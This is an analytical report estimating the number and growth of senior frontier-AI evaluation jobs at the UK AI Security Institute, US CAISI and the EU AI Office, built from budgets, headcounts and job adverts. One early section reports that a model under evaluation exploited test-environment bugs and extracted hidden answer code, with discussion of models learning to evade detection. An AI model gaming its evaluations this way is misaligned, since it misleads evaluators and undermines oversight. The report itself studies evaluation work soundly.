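# How many senior frontier-AI evaluation jobs exist, and how fast their number is growing

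## What a senior evaluation role is and how the posts are counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Around the release of such a model, specialists run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do things that could cause severe harm, such as help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack unaided, or do the research that produces a stronger successor. The results are incomplete and seldom decisive on their own, so someone has to make a risk judgment about what they imply for further training, internal use or release.

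Four kinds of organization employ people for this work: government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office, evaluators independent of governments and AI developers, and the AI companies themselves, whose in-house groups are called preparedness teams here. No official count of the posts exists, so any total has to come from budgets, staff pages, job advertisements and statements about headcount, which vary considerably in quality. A figure is *reported* if the employer or a named source states it, *inferred* if it is calculated from reported figures, and *assumed* if it rests on judgment.

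The occupation is young. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known independent evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model reports starting in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. METR later described that early work as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that the findings would inform release. By September 2026 the list included fifteen reports, twelve of them in partnership with a developer.

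### One evaluation from threat to release

On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. It addressed the threat that an AI system might automate AI research itself. It could have addressed other threats, and the choice matters because evaluators don't test for dangers that nobody has identified. OpenAI has advertised a post for this step, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*. It asks the holder to develop threat models for misuse, loss of control and self-improvement, and to work with technical colleagues so that the evaluations cover the severe risks.

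For its tasks, METR used an existing suite of software problems, Time Horizon 1.1, which yields a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. Evaluation designers have to decide whether software problems are a fair stand-in for AI research and when to retire a suite. METR regards this one as close to saturation, meaning that the best models are nearing the end of its scale, and is building a replacement.

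The evaluators then have to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A weak attempt makes a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw reasoning text, and a guide to setting up its harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows how much such things matter. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. Evaluators have to decide when to stop, and whether to present the score as a ceiling or only as a lower bound.

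Grading GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to be the hard part. The model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
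|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, though both come from the same data. The estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, also changed, falling from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human review, according to OpenAI.

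METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, would not enable fully automated AI research, and fell short of "Critical", the upper threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. No scoring rule produces a conclusion like this, and it is weaker because part of the evidence came from the company being assessed.

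In the same document, METR also judged the model's overt misbehaviour to be a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse misbehaviour. It wrote that much cleaner behaviour in future models could make it more concerned, since those models might have learned to evade detection. This judgment is open to dispute, but no one would reach it just by counting incidents.

OpenAI made the release decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 family as "High", the threshold below Critical, in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and placed it below High in self-improvement. That last finding is stronger than METR's, which ruled out only Critical. OpenAI began with a limited preview for trusted partners, at the request of the US government. It also justified a phased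 release on the grounds that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. METR warned readers not to mistake its evaluation for formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

Parts of this sequence are now routine enough to write down. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members, mostly national governments. It covers setting objectives, choosing existing tests, elicitation, running and debugging. A competent engineer can follow its advice, such as to tune the prompts on 70–80% of the test items and keep a separate 20–30% for the final score. The guide leaves out how to build new evaluations and how to interpret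 results, which are the tasks that employers give to their senior people. The omission does not prove that these tasks are hard to write down, because the Network wrote the guide for newcomers who will start with ready-made tests.

### Which posts are senior

A role is senior if its holder designs evaluations, leads the people who run them, or signs off on risk conclusions.

OpenAI's advertised *Head of Preparedness* post meets every criterion. The holder leads the development of capability evaluations, runs a small team, and guides how results are interpreted so that they inform launch decisions. The threat modeler doesn't have to manage anyone but still counts, because they shape what the evaluations cover and help estimate how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

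Job titles are a poor guide to which posts are senior evaluation roles. OpenAI has advertised for research engineers on its preparedness team who would "own the scientific validity" of its capability evaluations, which is a senior duty under a modest title. METR (2026) asks for at least eight years of experience from an infrastructure engineer, but that person will manage cloud services rather than evaluate models.

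The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement covers both senior and non-senior posts. The team tests the safeguards of frontier models by attacking them. Its research scientists typically pick the questions, design the experiments and own the conclusions, while its research engineers typically lead execution. The Institute accepts candidates for either track at any level from junior to principal, so the advertisement alone doesn't show whether it will hire a principal scientist, who would count as senior, or a junior engineer, who would not.

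The count includes senior people who make assessments but never run a model. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews. METR (2026) made an assessment when it reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risks of automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the decisions this work involves, such as how hard to resist a company's redactions, or whether to drop an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central.

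Several neighbouring jobs do not:

- Routine product testing, for example whether a customer-service chatbot gives correct answers.
- General alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended. The post in OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* advertisement is senior and concerns safety, but its purpose is to improve models' behaviour rather than to assess their danger.
- Policy work without assessment duties, such as drafting legislation.
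- Writing about safety work, as in OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* advertisement.

Some posts are harder to classify. In METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertisement, most of the work is running models, checking transcripts and building software, but METR also wants the holder to write up conclusions and have good views on "what matters for risk". The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* would refine research questions and recommend which projects to stop, but would not be responsible for the findings. OpenAI has sought a data scientist for its preparedness team who would mostly work on safeguards and monitoring, and has advertised for a *Program Manager, Safety* to coordinate the safety review. Such posts are best left out of the low end of an estimate and included at the high end.

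### Filled, budgeted and advertised posts

Even with a firm definition of the role, the number of posts depends on whether one counts those that are filled, budgeted or advertised. A budgeted post has money committed to it, whether or not anyone has started. An advertised post is open to applicants.

OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness, reported in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), shows how the budgeted, advertised and filled counts can differ. During such a search, if the post is vacant, it adds one to the budgeted and advertised counts and nothing to the filled count. OpenAI has since closed the listing, so the post no longer adds to the advertised count. That would be true whether the company hired someone or gave up the search.

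Filled posts show how many people do the work now, but they lag behind funding, sometimes by a long way when recruits need security clearance. Budgeted posts show how many jobs an employer could support, but employers do not always manage to spend their budgets. Advertised posts show recruitment at one moment. They miss jobs that go to internal candidates or to people the employer approached privately, and some listings are not for an actual job. METR's recruitment feed held three listings in June 2026, and one was a general expression of interest that had been there since January 2023. METR describes it as a roster that it reviews occasionally.

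### Three formulas

Where an employer publishes its headcount, the number of senior posts follows from two shares:

**senior posts = headcount × share doing evaluation or risk assessment × share of those who are senior**

If a hypothetical evaluation organisation has 100 people, 40% of them do evaluation or risk assessment, and a quarter of those are senior, it has 100 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 senior posts. All three inputs are assumed.

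The headcount is usually the best-known input, so most of the uncertainty comes from the shares. Suppose the organisation is known to employ 100 people, but the first share could be anywhere from 30% to 50% and the second from 15% to 35%. The estimate then ranges from 4.5 to 17.5, almost a fourfold spread.

When only the money is public, a different calculation applies:

**posts a budget can carry = annual budget × payroll share ÷ loaded cost**

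The loaded cost is the yearly cost of one employee, including pay, taxes, benefits and overheads. With a budget of $50 million, 60% of it for payroll, and a loaded cost of $250,000, the organisation can fund $50 million × 0.60 ÷ $250,000 = 120 posts of all kinds. Applying the same two shares as before gives 12 senior posts.

The budget formula also helps check its own inputs. At a loaded cost of $400,000 per person, the same payroll would cover only 75 people, fewer than the organisation already employs, so at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong.

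A job-seeker cares less about the stock of posts than about how many come open:

**annual openings = senior posts × (growth rate + turnover rate)**

If the organisation grows by 20% in a year, from 100 people to the 120 it has budgeted for, and 15% of its ten senior staff leave, it has 10 × (0.20 + 0.15) = 3.5 senior openings that year. Two are new posts and the other one or two are replacements. If each takes four months to fill, slightly more than one is open at a time. So the same organisation has ten filled senior posts, twelve budgeted ones and about one advertised.

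There are fewer places for newcomers than there are openings. Employers will fill some openings by promoting their own staff. Moves between employers also inflate the count, because a senior evaluator who changes organisations fills one opening and creates another without adding anyone to the field.

### Counting errors

Staff pages omit people because some employees prefer not to appear, recent hires take time to be added, and an institute that does classified work has reason to keep names off its website. If the invented organisation listed only 80 of its 100 staff, a count from its page would give 8 senior posts instead of 10.

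Counting all "technical staff" as evaluators produces an error in the opposite direction, because the phrase can include anyone from the researcher who designs the tests to the engineer who keeps the servers running. If 70 of the 100 people are technical, treating them all as evaluators gives 17.5 senior posts, 75% more than there are.

Secondees (staff on loan from another employer) and contractors can be counted twice, both at the organisation that pays them and at the one where they work. The AI Security Institute lists secondment as one way to join. METR partners with the Institute, gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and has run pilot assessments with several AI companies, so its staff's work can appear under four kinds of employer. Embedded evaluators, who belong to an independent organisation but work inside an AI company, could also be counted twice. Counting each person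 only at the organisation that pays their salary avoids this.

One advertisement may also cover several hires. METR has merged applications for research engineers, research scientists and research stream leads into a single listing for a "Member of Technical Staff". A stream lead would very probably be senior, but the listing uses only the general title and doesn't include the number of vacancies. Of the three listings in METR's June feed, one was for infrastructure, one was the standing roster, and the third was this general listing, which could have covered any number of jobs, senior or not.

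## Posts in national AI safety and security institutes

The link between public funding and evaluation posts is easiest to see at the UK's AI Security Institute, because its planned budget, pay scale and rough staff figure are all public. By its own count, its technical staff has also grown quickly, from over 30 to over 100 now.

### What the UK government has committed

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government started in 2023 with £100m. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it received £240m in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead. Press reports, such as Mint's in September 2026, tend to put that sum next to an annual budget of about £66m, which can mislead readers into thinking that the institute has both.

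The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute at the time, allocated it £66m for 2025/26 and £60m for each of the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which add up to the £240m (DSIT, 2025). The institute therefore started the current financial year with 9% less in cash terms than the year before, and inflation will further reduce the value of the flat £60m. DSIT noted that the money would maintain current operations. Until October 2026, the institute could therefore grow only by cutting something else.

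Cumulative funding totals are less useful. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's backing at £360m. The £100m and £240m add up to £340m, or £406m with the £66m for 2025/26, so it isn't clear what the newspaper counted.

The outlook improved with the Budget of 28 October 2026. Four days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for the institute, to cover research, tests of new AI systems and the development of technical standards. Professional Security (2026) reported the same figure from the Budget itself. Neither gave a period for the money, although the Treasury gave three years for a smaller item, £23m for an AI Economics Institute. If the £120m covers the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the institute will have about £100m a year, two-thirds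 more than planned. If it is spread over two years, the annual budget will double to £120m for those two years and then return to £60m.

### Payroll, grants and computing

Only part of this money pays salaries, and the institute's pay scale gives a rough idea of how much. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advertisement, lists five pay levels between £65,000 and £145,000, with an employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. A post in the middle of the scale pays about £110,000, of which £61,620 is base salary. The pension adds roughly £18,000 and employer's national insurance, a payroll tax, roughly £16,000, for a total of £144,000. An assumed £16,000 for office space, equipment and training brings the full cost of the post to £160,000.

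If the institute employs 150 people, including policy and operations staff, its payroll is about £24m, or 40% of its current £60m budget. The headcount and average cost per person are both assumptions, but salaries would not use up the budget even if both were much higher. Employing 200 people, all at the top pay level, would cost about £41m and leave nearly a third of the budget for other things.

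Some of the AI Security Institute's budget goes to grants. The institute advertises more than £15m in grant funding, which appears to be a total rather than a yearly figure. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects under its Alignment Project, a £27m grant programme. Partners supply some of that money, so only part of it comes from the institute's budget. The grants support researchers elsewhere, and most of their posts fall outside the count, which excludes general alignment research.

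The institute has priority access to over £1.5bn of public computing facilities. That is about 25 times its annual budget, so it can't be paying for them itself, and the Spending Review listed the expansion of one of them, the AI Research Resource, as a separate item. The £1.5bn therefore doesn't affect how many people the institute can hire. But the institute presumably still has to buy some computing and model use commercially, and these costs rise as evaluators give models longer to work. If its budget grew, the institute might reasonably spend the extra money on longer tests instead of more evaluators.

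### How many people work there

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". The institute says it has more than 100 *technical* staff, and it lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. DSIT (2026) supports the institute's figure: in its annual report for the year to 31 March 2026, the department wrote that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. The newspaper probably rounded the figure or mistook the technical staff for the whole workforce. Total headcount must be above 100, and the 150 used in the payroll calculation is a guess.

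Not all the technical staff are evaluators. The institute lists seven example research areas, and it also recruits for work on chemical and biological weapons, which is not among them. In 2026 it was recruiting for a single Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team that covers two of the areas, cyber misuse and autonomy. The right-hand column below is a judgment about each area as a whole, based on the previous section's definition of an evaluation role.

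| Area or team | What the staff try to find out | Evaluation work? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and autonomous systems | Whether models can carry out cyberattacks, work unaided for long periods and do AI research | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Whether models help people make weapons | Yes |
| Safeguards, including the Misuse Red Team | Whether attackers can get past a model's protections | Yes |
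| Human influence | Whether AI systems can change people's views or reduce their autonomy | Mostly |
| Control | How to oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned | Partly |
| Alignment | How reliably systems behave as intended, and how to improve this | Partly |
| Societal resilience | How society can adapt as AI spreads through critical sectors | Mostly not |

Much of the cyber and autonomy team's work is building tests, as well as running them. The team maintains a suite of hacking challenges and a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, and it keeps making the ranges more realistic. One of the institute's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety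 testing, and it published findings six days later. Working at that speed requires people who can interpret results quickly, so the team needs its own senior staff and can't leave that judgment to the institute's leadership.

The institute names five leaders on its website:

- Adam Beaumont, interim director, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ
- Jade Leung, chief technology officer
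- Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist
- Chris Summerfield, research director
- Ian Hogarth, chair

All but Hogarth's are probably senior evaluation posts, assuming these executives set the testing programme or approve its conclusions. A chair and an advisory board oversee the organisation less directly. Xander Davies, who leads a red team, brings the number of publicly visible senior posts to five. He was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him, which shows that the institute will put someone without a long career in charge of a team, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

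Some of these posts are filled temporarily or by people who also hold other roles. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported Beaumont's appointment in autumn 2025, after the founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior job in DSIT. Beaumont was still interim director in May 2026. By then Leung had also become the prime minister's AI adviser, so a count of posts slightly overstates the time that senior people spend on evaluation.

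The five visible posts are certainly an undercount, because the other teams must have leads too. Applying the headcount formula to the technical staff gives a better estimate. If there are 110 technical staff, 60% of them do evaluation or risk assessment, and a quarter of those are senior, there are about 17 senior posts. The estimate falls to 10 with 100 staff and shares of 50% and 20%, and rises to 32 with 130 staff and shares of 70% and 35%. Only the lower bound of 100 staff is reported, and both shares are assumed.

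Estimating from the number of teams gives a similar answer. Six of the areas in the table involve evaluation at least in part. If each has a lead and one to three other senior researchers, there are 12 to 24 senior posts, or 16 to 28 with the four executives. This estimate also relies on assumptions, but different ones, so the agreement is mildly reassuring.

### What the 2026 Budget could add

The extra £120m should raise the number of budgeted posts, but the size of the increase depends on how many years the money covers. The table below assumes that the institute spends 40% of the new money on staff, at a loaded cost of £160,000 per person, and that two-thirds of the recruits are technical. As before, the evaluation share is 60% and the senior share is 25%.

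| Period the £120m covers (assumed) | Extra money a year | Extra posts of all kinds | Extra senior evaluation posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £60m | 150 | 15 |
| 3 years | £40m | 100 | 10 |
| 5 years | £24m | 60 | 6 |

If the institute spends only 20% on staff because testing takes up the rest, every figure in the last two columns halves. The money could therefore fund between 3 and 15 more senior people, and ten is a reasonable middle guess. If the institute hires those ten over three years and a fifth of its current 17 leave each year, about seven senior posts would open each year, roughly half of them replacements.

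The rest of the Budget's AI security money will create few posts of this kind. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the AI security measures at over £415m, including the institute's £120m. A £60m National Cyber Shield and a £70m centre for finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure will use AI to defend other systems rather than test frontier models.

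The National Agentic Security Unit is the most closely related body. The Budget gave £40m to establish it to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", in which AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions by themselves, do things that nobody authorised. This work is incident investigation, not evaluation, but the skills overlap because an investigator also has to reconstruct what a model did and judge whether it could happen again. The AI Security Institute was already looking for such people in August 2026, when it posted an *Expression of Interest* for technical roles in agentic controls and forensics. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department on ways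 to contain agentic incidents. This does not establish that the new unit will be part of the institute.

If the £40m lasts four years and 60% of it pays salaries (both assumed), the unit could employ just under 40 people. Perhaps a tenth would make senior-level judgments about the risks of models. A cautious estimate would therefore add between zero and four senior posts for the unit.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is bigger, but it adds nothing to the count unless it starts testing models for dangerous capabilities. It will use AI to detect biological threats early and to discover vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100m, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200m, mostly in computing and model credits, which can't fund salaries. The lab will be an independent non-profit, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك"* (2026),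 so its staff would not belong to the AI Security Institute. It may well compete with the institute for the few people who understand both biology and AI.

### The United States

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. The New York Times expected it to receive about $10m in 2026, and Mint later gave the same figure for CAISI's annual budget. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the UK institute's £60m is worth about $80m, eight times as much.

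Any headcount based on that budget is an inference. If 40% to 80% of the $10m pays for staff, at an assumed loaded cost of $250,000 per post, it covers 16 to 32 posts. Perhaps half of those staff do evaluation and a quarter of the evaluators are senior, which gives three senior evaluation posts at the midpoint of 24 posts. Varying the shares as for the UK gives a range of one to seven.

The true number of people at work could be higher for two reasons. First, staff on loan from other agencies would do evaluation work at CAISI without appearing in its $10m, because they are counted at the lending agency. Second, CAISI's duties could change. In May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that resembled the British approach, and three senior evaluators would struggle to vet every major release. Rules under consideration don't fund any posts, however, so they add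 none to the count yet.

The estimate also assumes no evaluation posts in the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026. The force may hire its own testers, but it could equally direct those already employed by agencies.

### Institutes in other countries

According to The New York Times, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one. South Korea also has one. Australia's opened only in 2026, the year after Leung travelled there to meet government leaders. The British institute announced a closer partnership with it in May.

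The estimate for these eight institutes is based on an assumption, not on their budgets or staff figures. An institute that coordinates tests by universities or existing agencies may employ no senior evaluators, whereas one that tests frontier models itself needs at least one or two. If only three of the eight employ any, with one each, the total is 3. If all eight employ three, the same as the middle estimate for CAISI, the total is 24. The middle figure of 12 is just a convenient midpoint.

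| Institute | Budget | Staff | Filled senior evaluation posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m planned for 2026/27 (reported) | Over 100 technical, year to March 2026 (reported) | 10 to 32, middle estimate 17 (inferred) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10m for 2026 (reported) | 16 to 32 (inferred) | 1 to 7, middle estimate 3 (inferred) |
| Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea together | Not used | Not used | 3 to 24, middle estimate 12 (assumed) |
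| **All** | | | **14 to 63, middle estimate 32** |

The range for the total is wider than necessary, since the rows are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values at once. The estimate for the eight smaller institutes is the least reliable. It makes up more than a third of the middle estimate for the total, and actual staff lists could change it substantially in either direction. Even so, the number of senior posts in national institutes is very probably in the tens.

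### Where money stops short of posts

DSIT described its published allocations to 2029/30 as a guide and said that it would move money away from programmes that underspent. If hiring is slow, unfilled posts leave money unspent, which is then a reason to give the institute less funding. It is unclear whether this rule still applies, because DSIT no longer exists, but the risk is common in public budgeting and the new £120m has no published timetable to protect it.

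Civil-service rules also cause delays. The programme manager job advertised in August 2026 requires security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. That excludes many people who have done this work at American companies. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that long clearance processes can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings, and that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. The institute gets around some of the rules by topping up civil-service base pay with a technical allowance, which makes up almost half of the salary at the highest level, but the resulting ceiling of £145,000 is still far below what AI companies offer. Some employees regard the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they always meant to leave. Their departures harm continuity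 but open up posts even when the budget is flat.

Changes of political remit are harder to plan for. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented its work as part of safeguarding national security. The change favoured posts in cyber and weapons risks over those in other kinds of harm. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026) reports a warning from Hogarth, the institute's chair, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think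 tank, that a new department costs at least £15m upfront, and more in lost productivity.

The case against the move looks weaker after the Budget. Within about three months of the reorganisation, the institute had secured new funding worth twice its annual budget, and the AI minister now attends cabinet. But staff losses would take longer to show, and a larger budget alone would not replace an experienced team lead.

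A more serious weakness is that the institute has no regulatory power and depends on companies to hand over their models. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US testing was complete. The British government negotiated with the White House to keep its access, and by 12 October the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No one is known to have lost a job over this short interruption, but for those weeks another government had cut off part of the work that the institute's staff were funded to do. A longer interruption would make it hard to justify new posts or to persuade senior evaluators to take them.

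## Posts at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request access to the most advanced models for evaluation and to fine companies that break the rules. To use those powers, it needs people who can test a model or find the weak points in a developer's own tests. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had such people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the office employed more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* in June 2026.

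### The staff count since 2024

When the Commission launched the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff. The office had more than 100 after its first year, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and more than 125 by autumn 2025. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it then planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. On 30 July 2026 a Commission official gave the total as 145, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The office therefore grew by at most 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026, although it may have hired others to replace people who left.

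Most of the AI Office's staff do not work on dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which deal with robotics and AI research, innovation policy, health, and AI for societal good. The other two enforce the AI Act. Regulation and Compliance (A.2) has 34 staff, and AI Safety (A.3) has 38.

Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article from tportal that draws on Politico, gave 37. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September New York Times report that gave about 40. Rounding, a few arrivals and departures, or different ways of counting seconded staff could explain the differences. The figures don't suggest that the unit grew much over the summer.

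### The 38 posts that depend on the next budget

Just before enforcement began in August, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. They are separate from the safety unit's existing staff, who also happen to number 38.

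The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes amending the AI Act so that the AI Office takes over the supervision of certain AI systems from national authorities. The Commission estimated that this would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, of whom it could redeploy 15 and would have to hire 38.

The new work mainly concerns AI systems, meaning products, rather than the underlying models. It covers products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission expected this work to overlap with its evaluations of models, so some of the 38 recruits will presumably do both, but it would be wrong to count all of them as frontier-model evaluators.

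The timetable seems to have slipped too. The proposal included six months of extra staff costs for 2026, which implies the Commission hoped to have people in place by about mid-2026. But in July 2026 it was only starting to look for candidates for 2027.

### From a budget line to a contract

Permanent officials hold posts in the establishment plan, which sets how many officials and temporary staff an EU institution may employ. They normally enter through an open competition. Those who pass go on a reserve list and wait for a department to choose them, which may never happen.

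Contract agents are outside the establishment plan, and the Commission can pay them from a spending programme, here Digital Europe. They also cost less than officials. The omnibus proposal's figures work out at about €188,000 a year per official and €101,000 per external staff member, a category made up mostly of contract agents. All 38 new posts are for external staff, so together they would cost a little under €4m a year.

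In July 2026 the European Commission invited people to express interest in about 40 contract posts, mainly in the AI Office's compliance and safety units (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). It expects to fill them during 2027. These are very probably the same posts as the 38, perhaps with a few replacements, because they serve the same purpose and depend on the same budget. Adding the two figures would count most of the posts twice.

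The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, without a number for each. Technology specialists may develop benchmarks and methods for evaluating models, run the evaluations, investigate possible infringements and deal with companies. The Commission lists ten kinds of expertise, any one of which is enough to apply. Three are close to the work of a frontier evaluator:

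- AI safety, including model evaluations, red-teaming and risk assessment
- AI security, including attempts to break into systems and assessment of offensive cyber capabilities
- Particular risk areas, such as loss of control, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Other applicants could qualify through knowledge of computing infrastructure, forecasting or project management. Legal officers need at least two or three years of relevant experience, depending on their degree, but the call sets no such minimum for technology specialists.

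Recruitment then works as follows:

1. Candidates register in the database of the EU's personnel selection office and send the Commission a separate form, for which the deadline was 8 September 2026.
2. The Commission stores the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant.
3. It may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both.
4. Anyone it hires gets a one-year contract, which it can extend to a total of six years.

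Unlike a reserve list for officials, this pool is open to people who have not yet passed any test, but neither guarantees a job. The Commission warns that it need not offer a post even to candidates who pass, and that it may postpone or stop the recruitment once the budget is settled. The 40 or so posts have therefore been advertised before they have been budgeted, which reverses the usual order.

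Even if every contract agent stays for the full term, the six-year limit will eventually open about one in six contract posts each year. It has no effect yet, since people who joined in 2024 will not reach the limit until 2030.

### How many posts involve evaluation

The AI safety unit has duties besides evaluation. According to *European Union, AI Office*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, these include drafting legislation, cooperating internationally and keeping member states informed about AI progress and risks.

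Even the technical staff may spend much of their time reviewing tests run by others. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice for checking whether a developer meets its obligations. In these dialogues, the office and companies discuss how the companies assess and reduce severe risks. If dialogue is not enough, the office may use its formal powers, such as requesting access to a model. Staff who judge a company's evidence still belong in the estimate, but the office may need fewer people to build tests than the UK institute does.

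The estimate below uses the same shares as the estimate for the UK institute's technical staff. These may be a little too high here, because the safety unit's 38 people include some without technical backgrounds.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in the AI safety unit (reported) | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| Share doing evaluation or risk assessment (assumed) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Evaluation posts (inferred) | 18 | 23 | 28 |
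| Share of those who are senior (assumed) | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Senior posts in the unit (inferred) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Lead Scientific Adviser, outside the unit (reported) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Filled senior evaluation posts** | **5** | **7** | **11** |

These figures include no posts from the compliance unit because its work is mainly legal. If a few of its staff also assess the risks of models, the total would rise by one or two.

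Three of the senior staff are publicly known. Matthieu Delescluse heads the safety unit. Simon Möller, who came from Google, leads on AI safety. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the Lead Scientific Adviser, and his work includes model testing and evaluation. According to tportal, the Commission does not name lower-ranking officials, so outsiders can't check the rest of the estimate against a staff list.

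The 40 posts planned for 2027 would add only a few more senior evaluators. If half go to technology specialists and the middle shares apply, the office gains three. If 30 go to technology specialists and the high shares apply, it gains seven. If the budget isn't approved, it gains none. The contracts' formal label, "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", doesn't rule out seniority, since some staff may design the Commission's evaluations.

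### Why hiring has been slow

The EU AI Office was slow to fill the two posts that should have shaped its technical team. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its setup began. They argued that the adviser should come from outside the EU institutions, because a respected scientist would attract others.

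The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Abate, as adviser. It announced the appointment in August 2026, about twenty months after applications closed in December 2024. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, also ran the unit. Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety. His inexperience may matter less for running investigations than for interpreting ambiguous test results, where he will have to rely on Möller, Abate and their colleagues.

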